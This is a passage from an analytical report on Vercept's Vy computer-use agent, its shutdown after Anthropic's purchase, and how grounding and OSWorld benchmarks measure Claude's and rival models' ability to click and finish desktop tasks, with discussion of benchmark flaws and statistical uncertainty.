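The formula assumes that the user notices every failure and that failures do no damage. Ehsani wrote that Vy "usually fails in visible ways", which would make that assumption reasonable. Anyone could see that the name was missing from Chintam's banner. But a wrong number in a spreadsheet is harder to notice, and data entry was among the main uses that Vercept advertised.

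Some users were bolder than Ehsani recommended. A reviewer quoted on Product Hunt's *Vy by Vercept* page found Vy "drastically better" than the alternatives, especially on longer tasks. The reviewer who praised its privacy let it do tedious work overnight and had also given it some web design. Neither account shows that her advice was wrong. Vy could have been better than its rivals at long tasks and still have failed at many of them, and the overnight work may have consisted of many short jobs.

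### How many people used Vy, and how often it worked

Vercept doesn't appear to have published any figures for Vy's users, revenue or success rate. Revenue was probably small. Vy was free when Fast Company tried it, and a commenter on the first launch had asked how Vercept intended to make money. The page for the second launch advertised "free options", which suggests there were paid ones by then.

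The January relaunch drew little public response. hunted.space's *Vy* page records 40 upvotes, two comments and 36th place for the day on Product Hunt. Product Hunt had not featured Vy, so it didn't appear on the site's landing page and few visitors would have seen it. Product Hunt's *Vy by Vercept Reviews* page later showed 224 followers and an average of 4.6 out of 5 from five reviews. A company that used Vy to process invoices would have had little reason to review it there, so these numbers are weak evidence that few people used it.

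In 2025 Ehsani told GeekWire that Vy's users included businesses automating their workflows, students streamlining their homework, and people with disabilities who connected their own speech-recognition software to Vy and controlled their computers by voice. She later said the most rewarding part of her work was getting messages from users with physical disabilities who could now do jobs they had thought impossible. Vy may be useful to someone who can't use a mouse even if it takes five minutes to complete a ten-second routine.

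Five reviews are too few to establish how well a product works. Even if all five reviewers had been satisfied and Product Hunt had picked them at random from Vy's users, the true share of satisfied users could have been as low as 55%, because at that rate five out of five would still happen about one time in twenty ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). The actual sample is worse than a random one because the reviewers chose themselves, and people who abandon a free app after ten minutes seldom write about it.

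A demonstration video has a similar weakness. If an agent completes a task in only 30% of its attempts, and its maker records ten attempts and publishes the best, the chance that the video shows a success is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would almost always produce a successful video too, so a viewer can hardly tell the two agents apart. Either video still proves that the agent can complete the task, which is useful to know about a new kind of product.

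Measuring reliability requires choosing the tasks in advance and counting every attempt, including failures. Vercept published such results for VyUI, but they measured whether the model could find things on a screen, not whether Vy would finish the job, which is what users wanted to know.

### The shutdown

Vercept told Vy's users on 25 February 2026 that the program would close, and its website gave 25 March as the final date. Users therefore had 28 days' notice, slightly less than the 30 days given in news reports. People who had waited for the Windows version had been able to use it for about four months.

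Vy almost certainly could not keep working without Vercept's support, because it needed the company's servers to choose each action. Many desktop programs keep working after their makers abandon them. An older kind of automation, a recorded script stored on a business's own computer, can run for as long as the software it operates stays the same.

Neither Vercept nor Anthropic seems to have explained publicly what would happen to saved workflows or to the screenshots users had uploaded. GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit* and SiliconANGLE's report mention the recommendation to switch to Claude, but no way to transfer workflows to it. Vercept may have given customers more detail in private. Without a transfer tool, users would have had to write out each workflow as instructions for Claude or teach it again to another program, which would be a lot of work for a business with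 a hundred workflows.

In *Anthropic buys Vercept, deepening push into AI task automation*, Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, recommended that companies buying from young AI suppliers start with small experiments that have clear measures of success, insist on the right to take their data elsewhere, and build systems from replaceable parts connected by APIs and open standards. The advice about data fits this case best, since Vy customers stood to lose their saved workflows. The advice about APIs is harder to apply, because people used Vy to operate software that had none. But Vy didn't require integration with a company's other systems, so customers had little to dismantle when it closed.

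Ashish Banerjee of Gartner, another research firm, argued that an AI supplier that can't keep its staff can't stick to its plans, and Tulika Sheel of the consultancy Kadence International advised buyers to look at how suppliers retain their researchers and engineers. Deitke's move to Meta makes that advice sound prudent, but Vy stayed open for more than half a year after he left. It closed when the three remaining full-time founders moved to Anthropic together, which good staff retention doesn't prevent. A contract guaranteeing six months' notice would have helped Vy's business customers more than checking staff retention.

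## Tests of finding the right spot on a screen

Vercept's published scores for VyUI, its screen model, came from tests of interface grounding, which measure how often a model finds a described item in a screenshot. AI companies and academic researchers use the same tests, so the scores give some idea of how good VyUI was and how much room for improvement Claude had when Anthropic bought the company.

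### How the tests work

In a grounding test, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "click the Save button", and it returns a single point, $(x, y)$. The makers of the test have already drawn a box around the right answer, from $x_1$ to $x_2$ across and from $y_1$ to $y_2$ down. The model's answer is correct if

$$x_1 < x < x_2 \quad \text{and} \quad y_1 < y < y_2,$$

and its score is the percentage of its answers that are correct. A click near the edge of a button counts as much as one in the middle, as it would in real software. A click one pixel outside the box is simply wrong, just like a click on the other side of the screen, although the first might do nothing and the second might delete a file.

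ScreenSpot, an early test of this kind, has 1,272 instructions for phones, desktop programs and web pages, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). ScreenSpot-V2 is a corrected version of the same size. ScreenSpot-Pro is much harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes it as 1,581 tasks in 23 professional applications, with targets that cover less than 0.1% of the screen on average. On a 2560-by-1600-pixel screen, that is less than the area of a 64-by-64-pixel square.

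OSWorld-G tests the ability to recognize items, match text, understand layouts and manipulate things precisely. It uses single screenshots, whereas OSWorld requires an agent to complete whole tasks.

Small choices in scoring can change a result greatly. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,500 screenshots of 1024 by 768 pixels and told them to answer in pixels. Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1000 instead. On that scale the center of the screen is (500, 500), but read as pixels, (500, 500) is 116 pixels too low. The model scored 3.1%, or 78.1% after the researchers converted its answers to pixels. A developer who knew about the problem could make the same conversion with a line of code, so the higher figure is a better measure of how well the model finds the right spot.

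Scoring can also be too lenient. In *Bel* (2026), a paper on improving visual agents without retraining them, the scoring program reads only the screen position the model gives. One small model often copied a fragment of the prompt's formatting where the action's name belonged and still got credit. A program that had to carry out the command might have rejected it.

Scores also depend on how much a model reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51.6% on PointerBench with reasoning turned off and 72.7% with it set to medium. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 3.5 points from the same change. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*, a guide by the team behind the MAI-UI screen models, criticizes AI companies for publishing grounding scores without stating the image size, the coordinate system, the prompt, or whether the model could zoom in. A gap of a few points between scores from different publications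 therefore means very little.

### What shrinking a screenshot does to a click

The program that carries out a model's clicks often has to shrink the screenshot before the model sees it. Suppose it halves a 2560 by 1600 pixel screenshot to 1280 by 800, and the model clicks 5 pixels to the right of a small icon's center in the smaller image. When the program scales the click back up, the error grows to 10 pixels. If the icon is 16 pixels wide on the real screen, its edge is only 8 pixels from its center, so the click misses, whereas a 5-pixel error on the full-size image would have hit the icon.

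More generally, if the program shrinks the screen by a factor of $k$ and the icon is $w$ pixels wide on the real screen, a sideways error of $e$ pixels in the image is harmless as long as

$$k \times e < \frac{w}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad e < \frac{w}{2k}.$$

For the 16-pixel icon, the model can be off by up to 8 pixels at full size, 4 pixels at half size and less than 3 at a third. Zooming in allows more error. If the program crops a region of 640 by 400 pixels and enlarges it to 1280 by 800, $k$ is one half and the model can be off by up to 16 pixels.

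This calculation covers only the model's aim. Shrinking the image also blurs small icons until they look alike, so a model with accurate aim can still click the wrong one. Zooming in helps with both problems but adds a step.

The published results fit this fairly well. Microsoft found that every model it tested became less accurate as interface elements got smaller. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) says that the best-scoring version of Qwen-UI-Agent, a model built for operating phones and computers, scored 76.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro from a single look and 81.5% when it could zoom in. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a way for a model to choose which parts of the screen to examine more closely. This method raised the score of Qwen3-VL, a general model, from 54.8% to 68.7%, and the model's accuracy on office software icons from 35.8% to 67.9%.

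On PointerBench, models were on average only 10.7 percentage points more accurate on the largest quarter of the targets than on the smallest quarter. Icons were a bigger problem than small targets, making up 38% of the targets in professional software but 57% of the failures of four leading models. The function of a button labeled "Export" is clear, whereas an icon of a box with an arrow could mean export, share or upload.

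### How models learn to click

A model needs many examples to learn grounding, each with a screenshot, an instruction and the right position. Web pages are a convenient source because a program can open a page, take a screenshot, get the position of every button and link from the browser, and have a language model write an instruction for each one. Microsoft's UI-E2I-Synth method produces instructions of this kind, and Microsoft reports that models trained with it were better at locating small elements. Those models also processed images in finer detail, so the data may not account for all of the improvement.

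*GroundingPI* (2026) describes in unusual detail how to train a small model of about 4.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model was first trained to interpret images and videos in general, then trained on eight kinds of location task, including finding the item to click on a screen. For the location tasks, several existing models proposed the answers, and examples were kept only if every part passed the checks. Training used about 720 billion tokens in total and ran on 128 graphics processors.

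GroundingPI represents positions with 1,000 special tokens, which mark evenly spaced steps across the image. On a screen 2560 pixels wide, one step is about 2.6 pixels, so rounding to the nearest step shifts a position by at most 1.3 pixels, which is too little to matter even for a 16-pixel icon.

In this phase the model learns to predict the correct position token the way a language model learns to predict the next word. A drawback is that the training penalty depends on how much probability the model gave the correct token, regardless of whether it favored the neighboring position instead or one on the far side of the screen.

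Reinforcement learning can fix this, because a program can check each answer against the known position and reward it accordingly. GroundingPI's makers had the model answer each prompt eight times. In a simplified form, training then gives each answer $i$ a weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s},$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average over the eight answers and $s$ is their standard deviation. Answers with positive weights become more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

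Suppose the reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and two of the eight answers hit. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each hit gets a weight of about 1.6 and each miss about −0.5. But if all eight answers miss, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the hardest examples. A graded reward helps because misses can earn different scores. GroundingPI trained the model to draw boxes around objects in this phase and gave partial credit for boxes that partly overlapped the correct one.

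No human has to judge the answers, so a company with enough screenshots and computing power can repeat this process millions of times. Anthropic had plenty of computing power, and other teams had already published reinforcement learning methods for grounding in 2025, so Vercept is less likely to have known a basic method that Anthropic lacked. Vercept could still have known a good deal that papers tend to leave out, such as which training examples make a model worse.

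### What Vercept claimed for VyUI

Vercept claimed from the start that VyUI was better at grounding than its largest competitors' models. The copy of the 2025 launch note on hunted.space lists GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude as the models VyUI had beaten, and refers readers to Vercept's website. When GeekWire covered the sale, it repeated the claim about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and attributed it to Vercept.

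The original results page no longer seems to be available. The only scores in circulation appear to be those The Decoder printed in February 2026:

| | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-V2 | GroundUI Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| VyUI | 92% | 94.7% | 84.8% |
| "OpenAI model" | 18.3% | 87.9% | 82.3% |

The table doesn't name the OpenAI model or date the tests, and it has no figures for Google or Anthropic. Vercept's own statement is therefore the only support for the claim that VyUI beat Gemini and Claude.

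The three OpenAI scores can't come from one model tested in one way. ScreenSpot-V2 is a corrected version of ScreenSpot. VyUI scored only 2.7 points higher on it than on the original, and Qwen3-VL with the closer-inspection method scored 3.2 points higher, but the "OpenAI model" scored almost 70 points higher. Corrections could explain that difference only if most of the answers in the original test were wrong, and then VyUI could not have scored 92% on that test.

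The 18.3% probably belongs to an older general model such as GPT-4o, which had little training in clicking, and the 87.9% to the model behind Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent. If so, the large lead on ScreenSpot is weak evidence of VyUI's ability. The ScreenSpot-V2 scores are more useful. VyUI's lead of 6.8 points over 1,272 instructions is far too large to be luck, and VyUI made fewer than half as many errors as its rival. On GroundUI Web, its lead was only 2.5 points.

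Nobody outside Vercept seems to have reproduced these scores. GeekWire reported in 2025 that Vercept planned to offer VyUI to developers through an API, which would have let outsiders test it. An independent test would also have had to rule out that VyUI was trained on the test material, which is public. This concern is realistic, since the method in *Learning from Reliable Negatives* openly trains models on the tests' screenshots and instructions, though without the answers.

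None of this suggests that Vercept made up its numbers. Its founders included leading computer vision researchers, and 94.7% was a believable score for a good specialist model in 2025. But the table has no result for ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test on which the leading models still made many errors, and Vercept would have had good reason to publish a strong score there.

### General models against specialists

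When Vercept started, a specialist screen model had a clear advantage over most general ones. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GPT-4o scored 0.8% and OS-Atlas-7B, a much smaller model built for screens, scored 18.9%, according to figures collected in *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026). Claude was an exception. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* lists an early version of its computer use at 17.1%, almost level with OS-Atlas.

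By the fall of 2026, the best general models had overtaken the specialists. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools. Qwen-UI-Agent, a specialist, scored 76.6% without zooming, and *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 76.0% for its specialist model for finding things in images. These scores come from separate publications, so a lead of about 6 points isn't conclusive on its own.

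The other two tests are less useful for comparing Claude with specialist models, because Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 gives no results for either test. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives its model 78.5% on a refined version of OSWorld-G. ScreenSpot-V2 hardly distinguishes between good models any more. Qwen-UI-Agent scored 97.5% on it, and the baseline that GroundAnything was meant to improve had already reached 94.9%, slightly above the 94.7% that Vercept claimed for VyUI.

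PointerBench allows a fairer comparison because Sacco and colleagues ran all the models themselves, on the same screenshots. They tested general models alongside 39 specialist setups, each with the prompt and coordinate system it was trained for. The test has 500 targets each in spreadsheets, text documents and professional applications.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best specialist |
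|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 88.8% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 68.4% |
| Text | 49.0% | 63.2% | 69.6% | 53.4% | 34.0% |
| Professional applications | 78.8% | 81.2% | 82.4% | 82.0% | 75.4% |
| Average | 72.2% | 81.1% | 83.2% | 77.7% | 59.3% |

Most specialists scored zero on 134 of the text tasks because the right answer was a box around a passage and they can only return a point. Without those tasks, the best specialist's score on text rises from 34% to about 46% and Fable 5's from about 70% to 75%, which narrows the gap from about 36 points to about 29.

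In professional applications, however, the best specialist came within 7 points of Fable 5. The specialists in this test have at most 32 billion parameters and are probably much cheaper to run than a leading general model. An agent that makes thousands of simple clicks a day might still do better using a specialist to click and a general model to make decisions, which is roughly how Vy seems to have worked. Anthropic had less use for that arrangement because its own model could do both.

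The finished VyUI model therefore looks like a minor part of what Anthropic bought. Any lead it had in 2025 was over a model that OpenAI has since replaced with far better ones.

### Claude's clicks before and after the sale

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in February 2026, missed almost a third of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. It scored 69.0%, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the next version. Opus 4.7 reached 79.5%, and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May, reached 82.3%.

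Claude's score rose by 13 points in the three months after the purchase, and 10.5 of those points came with Opus 4.7, the first of the two new models. Most of that 10.5-point gain probably came from work that Anthropic had begun before Vercept's staff arrived. They can't have started much before March, and a company has to prepare the data, train the model and test it before a release. They may have contributed something in the last stages of training. Some of the gain could also be due to larger screenshots or different test settings.

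Giving Claude tools nearly erased the difference between the two new models. With Python to crop and enlarge the screenshot, Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.9%. *MHVF* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 87.9% as well, with a cropping method. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 without Vercept's help, so a large AI company did not need to buy Vercept to become very good at grounding, though doing so could have made the job faster.

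It is harder to tell how well later Claude models do on this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has no section on ScreenSpot-Pro. This may simply be because companies often drop a test when scores near the maximum.

PointerBench also allows a comparison of models from before and after the sale, since Sonnet 4.6 came out shortly before it and Opus 5 and Fable 5 came out after. Fable 5 scores 11 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on average, with the largest gain in text (almost 21 points) and the smallest in professional applications (under 4). But Sonnet is a smaller and cheaper class of model, so the release dates don't explain all of the difference.

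Text is also where Fable 5 is furthest ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the Vercept team gave Claude a distinctive advantage in grounding, it might show here, among other places. There is no direct evidence that the team did, and Sonnet 4.6, which came too early for the team to have influenced it, was already slightly ahead of two of the three GPT-5.6 models on text.

The remaining errors are concentrated in a few kinds of target. Fable 5 found every spreadsheet cell and header in the test, but only 78% of the thin handles for resizing a row. When the target was immediately before, after or between words, no leading model placed the cursor correctly more than half the time. An agent editing a document can often avoid this problem by double-clicking a word to select it, or by clicking anywhere in the line and moving the cursor with the arrow keys.

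### From single clicks to whole tasks

Small differences in accuracy add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 clicks, every click has to be right, and errors are independent of one another. The chance of finishing is then

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\% \quad \text{at 95\% accuracy, and} \quad 0.99^{20} \approx 82\% \quad \text{at 99\%.}$$

Raising accuracy by four percentage points more than doubles the number of finished tasks. This is the best argument for paying a team to fix the remaining grounding errors, even when a model already finds nearly every target.

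Putting a test score straight into the formula gives badly wrong results. With Opus 4.8's 82.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the formula gives a success rate of only 2% on 20-click tasks, yet the model completes most OSWorld tasks. One reason is that ScreenSpot-Pro's targets are unusually difficult, whereas most clicks in everyday work are on large, labeled buttons.

An agent can also notice a miss and try again, which raises its success rate a good deal, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task. But Sacco and colleagues point out that a wrong click can take the agent to an unintended screen and disrupt the steps that follow. And a model that has mistaken one icon for another may well do so again.

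Errors of that kind aren't independent, so the simple formula can underestimate how many tasks an agent finishes. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate in nine tasks out of ten, and 59% accurate in the tenth because the program is full of unfamiliar icons. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but it finishes 82% of the ordinary tasks and almost none of the difficult ones. That is about 74% overall, twice as many as the simple formula predicts, though the agent would finish almost no tasks for a user who works only in the program with unfamiliar icons.

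Planning errors limit how much better clicking can help. Each instruction in a grounding test specifies what to click, but an agent at work has to decide that for itself. If it picks a correct sequence of steps in only 70% of tasks, its success rate can't exceed 70% even with perfect clicking, and with 99% accurate clicks the rate is about 57%. Planning correctly in 90% of tasks, with no change in its clicks, would raise the rate to about 74%, which is more than perfect clicking alone could achieve.

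Claude now clicks ordinary controls well enough that Anthropic may have had more to gain from the founders' research on agents that plan and act in physical spaces than from VyUI.

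## Tests of finishing whole tasks, before and after the sale

OSWorld tests whether an agent can finish a whole task on a working computer. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet models' scores rose from under 15% in late 2024 to 72.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic released that model shortly before it announced the Vercept purchase, so the Vercept team can't have contributed to the improvement. Any effect of the team's work should appear in later models.

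### How OSWorld works

Xie, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions released the *OSWorld* test in April 2024. Its 369 tasks run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The testers restore the machine from a saved copy before each task, so every agent starts from the same point and can't do lasting damage.

The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, mostly in free programs such as the office suite LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Of these tasks, 268 need only one application and 101 need several. Thirty are impossible, typically because the program lacks the feature the user wants, and the agent passes these only if it reports that they can't be done. Agents had up to 15 steps per task in the original experiments, but up to 100 in most of the recent official results.

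In one task, the agent has to update a bookkeeping sheet with the transactions in a folder. A setup program puts the spreadsheet and pictures of the receipts on the desktop and opens the spreadsheet. The agent has to read each receipt and enter it correctly. When it says it has finished, or runs out of steps, a script copies the spreadsheet out of the virtual machine and compares certain cells with a version the researchers filled in. One misread amount in those cells can make the whole task fail. The script checks only the result, so an agent that edited the file with code would pass too.

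The researchers wrote 134 different checking scripts. If the task is to delete every cookie Amazon has saved, for example, the script reads the browser's stored cookies and confirms that none from amazon.com remain. The best agent of early 2024 passed 12.24% of the tasks, and Claude 3 Opus, working from screenshots, passed 2.42%.

The test needed more upkeep than its makers had expected. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group that maintains the test, describes how about ten people spent two months working on roughly 300 reported problems. Websites had changed their layout or started blocking automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts rejected correct answers. The revised version, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025. Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so many scores cover 361 tasks.

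### Claude's scores in order

XLANG Lab runs many models itself under uniform settings, and its project website, *OSWorld*, lists these official results separately from those that companies report. The table below uses official results at 100 steps where they exist, taken from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' table. The 2024 score comes from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. The score for Opus 4.8 comes from a comparison by R&D World (2026), which took it from Anthropic, and the score for Opus 4.7 comes from gentic.news, an aggregator and the weakest of these sources.

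| Claude model | Released | Score | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 14.9% | OSWorld, screenshots only |
| 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 35.6% | OSWorld-Verified, official |
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 41.4% | OSWorld-Verified, official |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 62.9% | OSWorld-Verified, official |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026, before the sale | 72.1% | OSWorld-Verified, official |
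| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 82.8% | OSWorld-Verified, settings unknown |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 83.4% | OSWorld-Verified, run by Anthropic |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 86.0% | OSWorld-Verified, official |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 83.4% | OSWorld-Verified, official |

Anthropic reported 72.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 85.0% for Fable 5. The official results are close to these figures, which therefore don't look inflated. Opus 5 scored lower than Fable 5 despite coming out later, which fits Anthropic's description of it as no more capable overall.

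Anthropic's rivals also improved quickly. OpenAI's specialized computer-use model passed 30.5% of the tasks in the official run of July 2025, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 reached 78.7% in 2026. CodingFleet, a less reliable source, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored an official 80.7% in July 2026. The benchmark tracker Steel.dev lists Alibaba's own figure of 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, the same score as Fable 5.

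Holo3, a specialist model from the startup H Company, scored 80.4% on this test in April 2026, two months after the sale. That was eight points above Sonnet 4.6. A small company could still compete on this test, at least for a while, which makes Vercept's decision to sell look somewhat less inevitable.

### Scores that change when the model doesn't

The step limit alone can change a score by 20 points. In the official runs, Sonnet 4.5 passed 42.9% of the tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 27.1% with 15 steps to 35.8% with 50, but no further after that. Newer models seem better at using the extra steps, perhaps because they recover from mistakes that would leave an older model stuck.

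This makes the rise from 14.9% hard to interpret. If Anthropic used roughly the original 15 steps in 2024, the fairest comparison for Sonnet 4.5 is 42.9% rather than 62.9%. The same 2024 model scores 22.0% on LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended*, probably because it was allowed more steps. The 14.9% score also predates the July 2025 repairs.

Anthropic changed its own test setup after the sale. It first reported a score of 79.6% for a model called Claude Mythos Preview and later reported 85.4%, a gain of 5.8 points with no change to the model. According to R&D World, Anthropic had fixed a bug in the tool that lets Claude zoom in on the screen and had raised the model's output limit from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. There is no public evidence that Vercept's staff fixed the zoom tool, though they were well qualified to do it and the timing would fit.

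The program around the model also affects the score. Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% inside an agent built by the company Pointer, which also let the model act by running code. Vercept had built such a program, Vy, so its team could have made Claude better at finishing tasks without training a model.

### How much of a gap is luck

A score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. If a model passes a fraction $p$ of $n$ tasks, and the tasks are like a random sample of similar work, the standard error of the score is

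$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.725 \times 0.275}{360}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6. With a different set of 360 similar tasks, a model this good would score between about 68% and 77% nineteen times out of twenty.

The gap between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. For two scores near 72%, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 2.4^2}$, or about 3.4 points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better. This applies to the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. The gap of 11.3 points between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 is more than three times its standard error and almost certainly real.

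The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty when comparing models, because they all attempt the same tasks and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for another. But a model can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The scores from ten official runs of an agent by Simular, another startup, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Most official results come from a single run, and the official table shows "0.0" beside them only because nobody repeated the test. Anthropic averages five runs, which removes much of the variation between runs but none of the luck in which tasks the test includes.

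### What critics found

The most thorough criticism of OSWorld comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. One of its researchers classified every task and another checked a sample. They concluded that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typing commands, and that an agent could do another 30% mostly with commands and short Python programs. For instance, an agent can fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet by writing a few lines of code and hardly touch the mouse.

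A model that passed every task in those two groups and scored 72.5% overall would have earned only 27.5 of the remaining 55 percentage points, which means passing half of the tasks that need the screen. Actual models fail some tasks in the two groups, so they do better than that on the rest, but the example shows how far a score could rise through better coding. The official Claude runs gave the model no separate tool for running code, but Claude can still open a terminal on the virtual desktop. Epoch AI found Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for editing spreadsheets in a setup without code tools.

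Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the script fails any agent that doesn't also set both times to noon, which the user never mentioned. In another, the user asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit", and any reduction passes, even to an unreadable 10%. In other tasks the hardest part is guessing what the user meant. An instruction to align a textbox to the right could refer to the box or to the text inside it, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether that was a fair question.

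This kind of test often scores runs wrongly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five tests had marked as failures. The agent had completed the task in 10.7% of them, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. If 10.7% of Sonnet 4.6's failures on OSWorld were also successes, its true success rate would be about 75% instead of 72.5%. But Qian looked only at runs marked as failures, and a script as lax as the one for zooming out can also count failures as successes.

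XLANG Lab had acknowledged many of these problems before Epoch AI's review. It began accepting several correct answers where an instruction allowed them, and it offered to run other people's agents on its own servers because testers had been altering tasks privately and reporting scores that nobody could compare. Its official table also marks which agents could run code. Epoch AI says the July 2025 revision changed most of the instructions and another 10% changed afterward, so a later model may score higher partly because the test has become fairer. XLANG Lab maintains that it mainly changed the checking scripts and altered instructions only where it had to. Every official Claude score dates from that revision or later, so only the smaller, later changes affect comparisons among them.

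### What "human-level" means here

Sonnet 4.6 matched OSWorld's human baseline of 72.36%. Computer science students with basic software skills set that baseline on programs they had never used, though gentic.news calls it a "human-expert baseline". An accountant who works in spreadsheets every day would probably have done much better on the spreadsheet tasks.

The students also took the original test, with its faulty scripts and unclear instructions. XLANG Lab carried their score over to the revised version without testing people again, as far as its announcement shows. Flaws in the test must have caused some of the students' failures, so people taking it today might well score higher.

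Most of the tasks are short. The students' median time was 112 seconds, and Epoch AI's example of a typical-length task takes six actions. Claude's rise from passing 15% of the tasks to 72% in sixteen months is an achievement, but it doesn't mean that Claude could replace an office worker, who has to keep track of a job for hours and is expected to notice when something has gone wrong.

### Longer tasks

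XLANG Lab released a harder test in June 2026, and its researchers now agree that high scores on the old one overstate progress. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim in an old-fashioned web portal. It has to follow a written guide, find the amounts in messy receipts, match them with emails and bank records, and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

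XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 web services for the test, so changes to real websites can't break the tasks. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the share of checkpoints the agent satisfies, weighted by importance. The full score counts only tasks in which the agent satisfies every checkpoint.

The table combines three sets of results. XLANG Lab ran the first with up to 500 steps. The second is Anthropic's, as Tabbit reproduces it. The third comes from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* and covers an "offline" subset of the tasks in a later version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1.

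| Model | Test | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0, XLANG Lab | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.0, XLANG Lab | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0, XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.0, Anthropic | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
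| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 89.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 79.5% |

The table does not show a single trend. Steel.dev warns that different releases of the test contain different tasks and grading, and that Anthropic changed both for its Fable 5.1 run. Changing the test version alone raised Fable 5.1's score by 5.6 points. Fable 5.2's 89.3% is also not necessarily the share of tasks it finishes. Fable 5.1 satisfied 77.9% of the checkpoints on OSWorld 2.0 but completed only 41.7% of the tasks, because a model that misses one checkpoint fails the whole task.

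With only 108 tasks, chance affects scores more than on the old test. The standard error of Opus 4.8's 20.6% is 3.9 points, so its lead over Opus 4.7 could easily be chance. The best before-and-after comparison is between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 when both could take only one action at a time. Sonnet completed 8.3% of the tasks and Opus 18.5%, a gap of a little over two standard errors. But Opus is a more expensive class of model, costing about $76 per task compared with Sonnet's $22.

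XLANG Lab's researchers attribute few of the failures to clicking. The agents forgot conditions in the instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and didn't check their work. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Qian's audit also found that poor planning and checking caused more of the genuine failures than poor clicking did.

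Mistaken clicks were still among the common faults of the models tested in *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals and used language models to judge whether agents reached each one. Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the ordinary test.

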